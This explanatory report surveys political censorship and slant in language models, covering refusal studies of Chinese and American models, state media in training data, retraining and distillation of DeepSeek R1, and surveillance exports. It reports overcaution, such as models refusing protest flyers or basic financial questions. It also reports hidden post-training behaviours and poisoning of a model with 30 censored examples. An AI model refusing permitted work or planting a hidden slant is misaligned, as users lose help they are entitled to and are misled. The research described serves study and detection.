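In a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared four Chinese and five American models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition. They generally put each question to each model 100 times, running some of the tests in 2023 and the others in 2025.

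| Model | Maker's country | Questions refused when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | United States | 0% |

Some answers were also wrong. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as the fact that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, but it answered far fewer questions.

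Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". A reader who had never heard of Liu would not know that this was false. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

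Chinese models might be less capable, or might have learned from an already censored web. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways. First, they also asked the questions in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese, as it would if the training text mattered, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Second, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on matters that Chinese people can discuss openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which it would not be if the Chinese models were just worse at answering.

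ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That timing fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also came from a university group, which might also explain its fewer refusals, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

China Media Project (2025), which studies the Chinese press, provides a better comparison because it followed a single company. DeepSeek built its R1 model from an earlier one, V3, so the two share the same pretraining. When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time in December 2024, and R1 did so 30% of the time. Web text can't explain that drop, so something DeepSeek did to the model after pretraining must have caused it, whether or not the company was aiming at politics. The May 2025 version of R1 gave more stock replies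 that read like statements from party representatives.

### The American government as examiner

The US State and Commerce Departments have also been testing Chinese models, according to a memo reported by Pakistan Today (2025) in July. They used a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the models followed Beijing's talking points. An official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

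The fullest results came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

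On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed misleading party lines in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These numbers are smaller than "four times as many" suggests. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the company's filters can't account for the difference between the models.

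CAISI has a stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese AI. President Trump's AI plan had ordered the evaluation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test also used only Chinese narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat Washington's. CAISI's main finding is still believable, because it agrees with the academic work and anyone can download DeepSeek's models to check it.

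CAISI has also published results favorable to a Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that answers from this model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish-speaking user might hardly notice the censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers the newer model's abilities and cost but gives no results on censorship.

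### Beijing's press in American models

Chinese state media have influenced AI models that Chinese law does not govern. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens across six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026).

CulturaX is a public collection of web text that developers use to train AI models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

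Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave each model the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of state media and checked whether it produced the rest. Five commercial models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training text included those phrases.

To test whether such text changes a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight American model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it on more Chinese documents. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on other news from state-controlled media, and a third on a random sample of the Chinese web. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of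 the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but more weakly. The researchers then increased the number of documents to 64,000 and asked each version whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random web text answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

The same pattern appeared in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. On questions not about China, they were no more likely to choose one language than the other. When another model did the judging, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

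The researchers also looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a particular language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The team later repeated three of its studies on newer models, and the pattern held. Of the nine newer models it compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages.

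This is strong evidence that training on state media can tilt a model, but weaker evidence of how much it has tilted any particular commercial one. Ordinary Chinese writers may also be more favourable to their government than English-language writers are, and the Llama experiment only approximates how companies train their products. The effect can occur without anyone trying to influence AI, because state outlets rarely charge readers while many independent newspapers have paywalls, which makes state coverage easier to collect. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with public health advice on vaccination, which suggests that any institution can have this influence if it publishes a lot of consistent text in a language.

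*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a peer-reviewed study, found signs of censorship in every model it tested. It warned that the bias could subject Chinese speakers abroad to a form of control meant for people inside China.

### Protest flyers and company policy

Some American models go further and refuse to criticise authoritarian rulers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write critical flyers and poems about governments and leaders. The Board sent its requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries.

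The averages hide large differences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers against Xi Jinping and all five against the king of Thailand, but wrote all ten against Donald Trump and King Charles, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi and the Thai king, and wrote in one refusal that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting a monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

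A warning about such laws could protect someone in Bangkok, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison, but a refusal does nothing to protect an Australian. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training text, raters or deliberate restrictions. It cautioned against trusting the models' own explanations, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump. No law in the United States or Australia required these refusals, and the companies could have trained their models differently, as Gemini 3 Flash shows.

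American models also have slants on domestic politics. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik cite several studies that found ChatGPT leaning to the left. In one, Fabio Motoki and colleagues found that its default answers were close to those it gave when told to answer as a supporter of the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain or President Lula's party in Brazil. Washington's rule on "woke" AI covers only what federal agencies buy, so these slants come from the training text, the raters and the companies' own choices. Companies do change how their models behave. Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people in 2024 after users complained about historically false images. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic has reported a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness, but the company wrote and marked the test and has an obvious interest in the result.

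European models have had less scrutiny. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims spread by China, in English and Mandarin. DeepSeek repeated them 40% of the time, France's Mistral 38%, and ChatGPT 13%. French law doesn't require Mistral to favor Beijing, so its score probably reflects poor fact-checking. That makes it harder to interpret a second NewsGuard test, in which five Chinese models repeated 40% of ten such claims in English and about the same share in Mandarin. NewsGuard concluded that Beijing's narratives were built into the models' design, but Mistral had almost the same rate without being designed that way.

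Europe does have laws on what people may say about politics and history. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France and Germany, and in November 2025 French prosecutors extended an investigation of Musk's platform X to cover posts in which Grok appeared to deny it. A European company therefore has a legal reason to train its model not to deny the Holocaust. Like China's rules, the ban is a public restriction on political speech, but a company can challenge a prosecution in an independent court, and the ban does not protect the government from criticism.

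### What the questions can and can't show

Much of the research on models' politics uses questionnaires written for people. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that these tests are biased and that users rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed list of opinions. Models also tend to prefer an option because of its place in the list, and can change their answer when the wording changes.

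Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik tested whether models from every country favour democracy. They gave six models four standard questionnaires, questioning each model in the main language of its home country. The first measures submission to authority, and the second measures support for hierarchy between social groups. The third asks about forms of government, such as rule by a strong leader or the army, and the fourth asks how important nine democratic rights are. In the table, a higher score is more democratic, and the maximum for each questionnaire follows from the paper's scoring formulas.

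| Model | Country | Authority (max. 80) | Hierarchy (max. 96) | Forms of government (max. 15) | Rights (max. 90) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Poland | 80 | 96 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Le Chat | France | 78 | 96 | 12 | 90 | 95.7 |
| ChatGPT | United States | 74 | 94 | 14 | 90 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | 64 | 94 | 12 | 89 | 33 |
| GigaChat | Russia | 64 | 85 | 9.5 | 90 | 19.8 |
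| JAIS | United Arab Emirates | 52 | 92 | 14 | 89 | 0 |

The overall index puts the models from democracies at the top, and Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik conclude that models reflect the political culture of their home countries. The individual scores support this much less clearly. JAIS has an index of 0 because it ranked lowest and the researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100, but it scored 89 out of 90 on democratic rights. On forms of government, it tied with ChatGPT for the most democratic score, while Poland's PLLuM scored as less democratic than DeepSeek. The statistical method behind the index weighted the scores on forms of government in the opposite direction from those on authority and rights, so a more democratic answer about military rule or strong leaders may have lowered a model's ranking.

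The models' answers differ clearly by country only on the questions about authority, and even that gap could come from the language of the questions, since nobody asked JAIS the same questions in Polish. The results do support the idea that models of every origin endorse democracy in general terms. But a model's rating of free speech is evidently a poor guide to what it will discuss. DeepSeek gave rights such as free speech and an uncensored internet near-maximum ratings for importance, yet Pan and Xu found that it refused about a third of their questions on Chinese politics.

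Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages, instead of giving the models a questionnaire. In a new conversation, they then showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The first question is much like one a user would ask to find out who Edward Snowden is.

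One study compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders. This comparison mixes the effects of origin and language, but each also had a separate effect, and the same model gave different judgements in different languages.

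Buyl and colleagues also found differences among models from the same country. American models differed in how they rated figures associated with progressive causes, and Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users. Teuken, a German model built to reflect European values, differed widely from the other models when it answered in French and Spanish. The researchers declined to name a neutral model because they doubt that neutrality is possible. Their method also has each model grade its own writing, which may miss any slant the model treats as normal.

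These studies suggest that a model's refusals depend mainly on who trained it, while its tone also depends heavily on the language of the question. Wording matters too. Pan and Xu point out that a question about "the artist" Ai Weiwei might get a different answer from one about "the pro-democracy activist" Ai Weiwei.

### Does political training spill into other work?

Most people who use these models for work never ask about Tiananmen Square, so a slant would matter more to them if it affected unrelated tasks. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 for this. The company requested 50 pieces of software, varying only a phrase that said whom the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It used 121 such variations and sent each request five times, running the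 weights without DeepSeek's filters. Another model then scored the code for security flaws.

R1's code had serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike collected 250 pieces of code for each variation, so 27.2% means 68 flawed pieces, compared with about 48 without the phrase. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in thirty, and CrowdStrike made more than a hundred comparisons, so this one could be due to chance. The company also says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong generally made the code less secure. A pattern across many variations would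 be much better evidence than a single result, but CrowdStrike published no combined figures for it.

The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 planned the software in detail in its written reasoning, then refused in its final answer. The refusals came from the model's weights, since no other software was running.

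CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits when companies worry about code from Chinese models. But it published its method, acknowledged that R1 was good at coding, and said that DeepSeek probably hadn't trained the model to write bad code. It also found the effect in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, though that is not an independent replication. An outside team could repeat the test fairly cheaply because the weights are public, although CrowdStrike's post lists the added phrases but not all 50 tasks.

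CrowdStrike's tentative explanation is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour well beyond that task. In February 2025, researchers showed that a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike suggests that the reverse may have happened with R1. Political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have affected its code. This is plausible, but R1 might also have written worse code because its training text associated Tibet with less advanced organisations, and CrowdStrike's test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

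### Which slants favour a state's power

The refusals in DeepSeek's weights pass the first of the four tests because they favour a political outcome. R1 may refuse to help a Falun Gong group in Canada build its website, which would extend a little of the Chinese state's power to silence the group into Canada. The filters around Ernie Bot also pass, but only for people who use Baidu's service.

The leftward lean of American models fails the test because it doesn't help or hinder a government that wants to silence someone, though it may annoy conservatives and perhaps influence some voters. Favourable Chinese-language descriptions of Xi Jinping are a harder case. Propaganda persuades people without silencing anyone, so this slant also fails the test as long as users can also learn about dissidents from the model.

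Claude Sonnet 4's refusals to write flyers against Xi and the Thai king pass the first test in the authoritarian direction, although an American company made the model and probably never intended them. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer against any of the leaders, which is closer to a democratic value. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company, refused three of the five flyers against Xi and four of the five against the Thai king.

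## Does a model's political slant survive when others adapt it?

DeepSeek's refusals are in its weights, which anyone can download and change, so a foreign company that uses the model doesn't have to accept them. Whether companies change them matters more than it did two years ago, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and firms in many countries build on them.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) found that 70% of new derivatives of open models (adapted versions that other developers publish) were based on Chinese models in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that relied on one family of models.

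Download counts are less dependable. Fortune (2026) reported that the open models of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family, were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. *The ATOM Report* counted only 2.04 billion total downloads up to March for all the models it tracks. The two evidently count different things, but both put Chinese models well ahead.

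Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its product Harvey Tenet this way, using Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chen (2026) reported this for Global Times in August, in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Moonshot had good reason to let others run its model. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing power. Open weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines, as Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*.

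The results Harvey announced covered legal skill and cost. A lawyer who uses Tenet to check a lease will probably never notice any political slant, but an asylum lawyer who asks it how China treats Falun Gong might, depending on how much of K3's political behaviour remains in Tenet.

### What stays behind on the maker's servers

Researchers have followed DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, more closely than any other Chinese model. Most people first used it through DeepSeek's own app. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested the DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba chatbots in Chinese from accounts set to New York. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot erased one of its own replies as the tester watched. A model can't delete text it has already produced, so the erasing must come from other software on DeepSeek's side.

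Such filters can interfere with work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about revenue and other basic figures at Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, because its annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's filter returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Models from Chinese providers refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts, and the other models never did.

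Moonshot's servers also have a filter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested requests based on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents, and Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 before K3 could answer. Harvey can avoid that filter for its customers' questions by running its own copy of the weights.

A model can behave very differently on its developer's service than when others run its weights. When researchers ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

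### What comes with the weights

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reported in February 2025 that R1's censorship seemed to vanish when people ran the model on their own computers, but later tests found censorship there too.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, listed 96 sensitive subjects, drawn largely from an archive of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these subjects from Twitter, Reddit and an AI model, discarded any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept those that R1 censored. R1 answered almost all of the remaining 10,030 questions with a stock statement favourable to China, skipping the written reasoning it normally produces first, and refused only 2.7% outright. The researchers then put the same questions to R1 in other languages and to related models.

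| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, in English | 100%, because of how the researchers chose the questions |
| R1, in Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, in Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, on Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1 1776, an American company's retrained R1 | 0% |

The table makes every model except R1 look less censored than it is, because the researchers picked questions that R1 had failed, so a question that R1 answers but V3 censors could not appear on the list. Still, R1's behaviour in Korean and Farsi shows that the censorship extended beyond users of Chinese and English.

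The censorship depended heavily on the task, however. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 of the deleted Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no censorship. An asylum lawyer who pasted a human rights report into R1 would probably get a fair summary, but one who asked about the same events without supplying a text might get a government statement.

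Later versions of a model can behave quite differently. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and China Media Project reported tests of the new version on 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, it answered only one completely. In English, it was, if anything, slightly more open than the original, though it still described Arunachal Pradesh, which India administers, as part of China "since ancient times". Newer models from other Chinese companies also censor heavily. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5, MiniMax's M2.5 and the May version of R1 honesty scores below 30% on censored subjects.

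Several teams have searched the models' internal activity for the source of this behaviour. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) studied smaller models trained on R1's answers and found patterns that track when they refuse to answer or skip their reasoning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

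*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) started with a version of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model, that had only been pretrained. It trained this version to imitate the internal activity of the finished, post-trained model on ordinary text. The imitation worked on every kind of prompt except those about subjects that are sensitive in China. The same procedure left no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. Post-training therefore seems to have given Qwen specific behavior on these subjects, beyond whatever it had absorbed from the Chinese web.

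### Refusals and opinions

Refusals are fairly easy to remove, as one would expect of a behaviour that post-training added in one place. Hobbyists publish edited copies of popular models, advertised as "uncensored", that mostly no longer refuse requests. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested whether such copies still reproduce Beijing's opinions.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored models on statements about Taiwan from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). In a recent Qwen model, the edit removed every refusal to answer questions about the events of 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model's answers still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, in English and in both Chinese scripts. They also used the Party's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them to the Party.

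Opinions are apparently harder to locate inside a model than refusals. When Ko tried to shift them by adjusting the model's internal activity, scores on new statements rose by only 0.04 to 0.06. Four sentences of standing instructions, of the kind any deployer can write, worked far better, bringing the edited Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97.

That result is strong evidence that a deployer's wishes can override the maker's at no cost, but it doesn't show that most deployers would know what instructions to write. Instructions about Taiwan probably do little for questions about Xinjiang, so the deployer has to know in advance which subjects to cover. Instructions could presumably push a model towards Beijing's view as easily as away from it.

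### The retrained R1

The best-known attempt to remove the censorship by further training came from Perplexity, an American AI search company, which released R1 1776 in February 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and retrained R1 with some 40,000 questions about them in several languages. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, the company reports that it checked the result on more than 1,000 examples, also in several languages, and that the model reasoned as well as before.

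Independent tests gave mixed results. In English, Perplexity's model censored none of its answers to the 10,030 questions that R1 had failed. China Media Project (2025), which tried Perplexity's free version soon after the release, also found most of the English answers more balanced, but the Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and, on Xinjiang, included the claim that foreign forces were making false accusations out of ideological bias.

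*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) identifies compression as a likely reason for some of the trouble. The researchers tested a smaller version of R1 1776 at full precision, with 16 bits per parameter, and compressed to 8 bits so that it would run on cheaper hardware. The compressed form refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, and the full form refused none. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

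Perplexity had evaluated the full version, but its live service for developers ran the compressed one, as one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Retraining may have changed many parameters so little that rounding them during compression undid the change. The mistake doesn't neatly explain China Media Project's results, though, since the compressed model also refused in English. Because Rager and colleagues mainly looked for refusals, a model could pass their test in Chinese while repeating the Chinese government's position.

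Retraining may also have made R1 1776 somewhat less accurate. Naseh and colleagues found a way of phrasing requests that made the original R1 answer 98% of the questions it had censored. They then had two OpenAI models compare 600 of those answers with R1 1776's. One model rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges can make such mistakes too, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But training a model to discuss subjects it used to avoid could plausibly also teach it to invent a few details.

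### Training a new model on the old one's answers

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a bigger one, a technique called distillation, because it is much cheaper than training one from scratch. If the small model also learns the bigger one's political slant, a company's model could adopt Beijing's positions even if the company never ran a Chinese model.

DeepSeek itself trained six small models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. These models censored almost nothing in tests by Naseh and colleagues, but Rager and colleagues found that one of them refused questions on many subjects sensitive to the Party, including Taiwan, protests and human rights. The two teams chose their questions very differently, and nobody has reconciled their results.

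An experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests that the outcome could depend on the training examples. When they added only 30 censored answers about Taiwan to an existing set of 1,000 examples for teaching a model to reason, the new model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change. Some of the censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

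Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company trained on R1's answers in January 2025, seems to have inherited a political slant. China Media Project found that it recommended "respect for differing perspectives" on Taiwan and then declared the island part of China. But the company had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the slant may have come from Qwen rather than R1.

A trait might also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. In an experiment published in *Nature*, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to owls and trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. That copy sometimes developed a preference for owls too. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) set up the same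 test with politicians in place of owls.

If political loyalty spread through subliminal learning, nobody could find it by reading the training data. So far the effect looks too unreliable to be a main way of passing on a political slant. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can appear briefly during training and then fade, that some never transfer, and that a modified form of training greatly reduces the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable part to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Many small companies use LoRA, so this explanation would narrow the risk without removing it. Thirty openly political examples are still much more dangerous than any amount of training data made up only of numbers, though a careful developer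 can find and delete them.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt shows how hard it is to trace a slant to its source. Ko asked this American model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The model's probability of "yes" was 0.91 when the statement was in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, 0.06 when the same Chinese sentence was in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and 0.03 in English.

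Nvidia discloses that it trained the model partly on data generated with Chinese models, but the web alone might explain the answer, as it did in the experiments with scripted news. Ko searched 740,000 web documents and found that texts about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often when written in Simplified characters as when written in Traditional characters. Nvidia states that it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English, where the problem hardly shows.

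### Do deployers check?

Open weights make a model's embedded values easy to change, at least for a company that knows what to look for. The practical effect depends on how many companies look, and the limited evidence suggests that few do.

In January 2025 Nvidia began offering R1 to businesses through its own software, at $4,500 a year for each chip. China Media Project tried it and found no sign that Nvidia had adapted the model, which called Taiwan's "reunification" unstoppable. Nvidia's policy describes trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility", but in practice Nvidia left the job to the developers who bought the service. Nvidia has more reason than most firms to care about the model's slant, since it depends on Taiwan for its chips and its chief executive was born there. Perplexity did care about the slant, but it served a version of R1 for weeks without checking it.

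Adapted models account for a minority of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions made up 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and versions with further pretraining another 16%. Most of these adaptations probably serve a practical purpose, such as improving medical answers or adding a language, and leave the model's political slant unchanged.

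Hobbyists do not seem to make "uncensored" models mainly to escape Beijing's censorship. If they did, most of these models would be based on Chinese ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 57% are based on Western models and 38% on Chinese ones, although Chinese models make up close to half of new uploads. Many people who run models at home want control over them. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a large online forum for such users, members complained about the "paternalistic" safety filters of commercial models and liked setting their own standards. They objected to American companies at least as much as to the Chinese state.

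Companies that rent an open model from a hosting firm know even less about what they are getting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts offer the same model with different compression and safety software. After Perplexity's experience, a customer might reasonably ask a host which version it runs, but nothing obliges the host to answer.

Leaving a model's political slant in place can be a sensible commercial decision. Retraining a model as large as R1 is expensive, and politically sensitive subjects rarely come up in most businesses. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) makes this point in its title. But the people harmed by the slant are mostly not the ones who choose the model. Suppose a Canadian city runs its parking and permits chatbot on an unmodified Chinese model, and a resident writes in Simplified Chinese to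 ask how to hold a vigil for the people killed in Tiananmen Square. The city's staff never see the reply because they test the chatbot in English and French, where it does well.

### Left on, but cheap to remove

A feature fails the second test if deployers simply switch it off. Filters on the maker's servers fail when someone runs the weights elsewhere, because the filters aren't part of the weights. Refusals and slanted answers in the weights generally pass, because deployers have to act to change them and most don't. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) says that restrictions in the weights accompany "every downstream copy, fine-tune, and deployment". That is right about a model's starting point, but R1 1776 and DeepSeek's small models show that later training can remove most of a restriction or fail to pass it on.

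Refusals do badly on the third test, the cost of removal, because a skilled company can quickly remove them in English and keep nearly all the model's abilities. Slanted opinions in Chinese cost somewhat more to remove, mainly because someone has to find them in every language and on every subject, then check again after each compression or update. Even so, removing them costs little compared with rebuilding a phone network. A city that didn't want to do the work could use another model and would lose little, since many open models run on the same hardware.

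Customers have less control over a model they can reach only through the maker's servers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. In the tests for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 Max returned server errors to some sensitive questions. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether the model was trained to refuse those questions or a filter blocked its answers. A customer can add instructions, but they have no effect on a filter that stops the question before it reaches the model. American companies that keep their weights private have the same power over their customers, who cannot, for example, retrain Claude to write a flyer against Xi.

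When DeepSeek released its stricter R1 in May 2025, it made that version the default in its app and for companies that paid to use its servers. A newspaper that had downloaded the January version could keep the model it had tested, but one that used DeepSeek's service got the new version, with its nearly complete silence in Chinese, unless it noticed the change and switched away.

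## Do countries that import surveillance technology become less free?

Removing thousands of police cameras from a city is harder than retraining or replacing a Chinese language model whose politics a company dislikes. Western politicians accused China of exporting dictatorship through cameras and internet filters years before they worried about its chatbots.

Much of the argument concerns "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to a police command centre and can often recognise faces. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, cite a count of 700 cities in more than 100 countries that had such a system from Huawei by 2019. In *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue from the growth of these exports that trade with China seems to be making developing countries less liberal, the opposite of what many in the West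 had hoped trade would do.

The rival view is that rulers buy surveillance tools for purposes they already have, from whoever will sell them. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, warned that analysts who overstate China's role ignore the companies in democracies that supply "bad governments". ICTworks, a website on technology in poorer countries, wrote that Western fears sometimes go beyond the evidence, and that Chinese systems often work less well abroad than their reputation suggests.

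Imported surveillance technology may make countries less free, but repressive governments may also be more likely to buy it, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose a government buys face recognition and then arrests twice as many protesters. The cameras may have helped the police find people, or the government may have already decided to crush the protests and bought the cameras as part of that plan. Simply comparing buyers with other countries can't separate these explanations.

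### Who buys, and when

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, tried to count who sells surveillance AI to whom. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of other companies in the business. They used software to find possible deals, which people then checked. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. The deals include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China.

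| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
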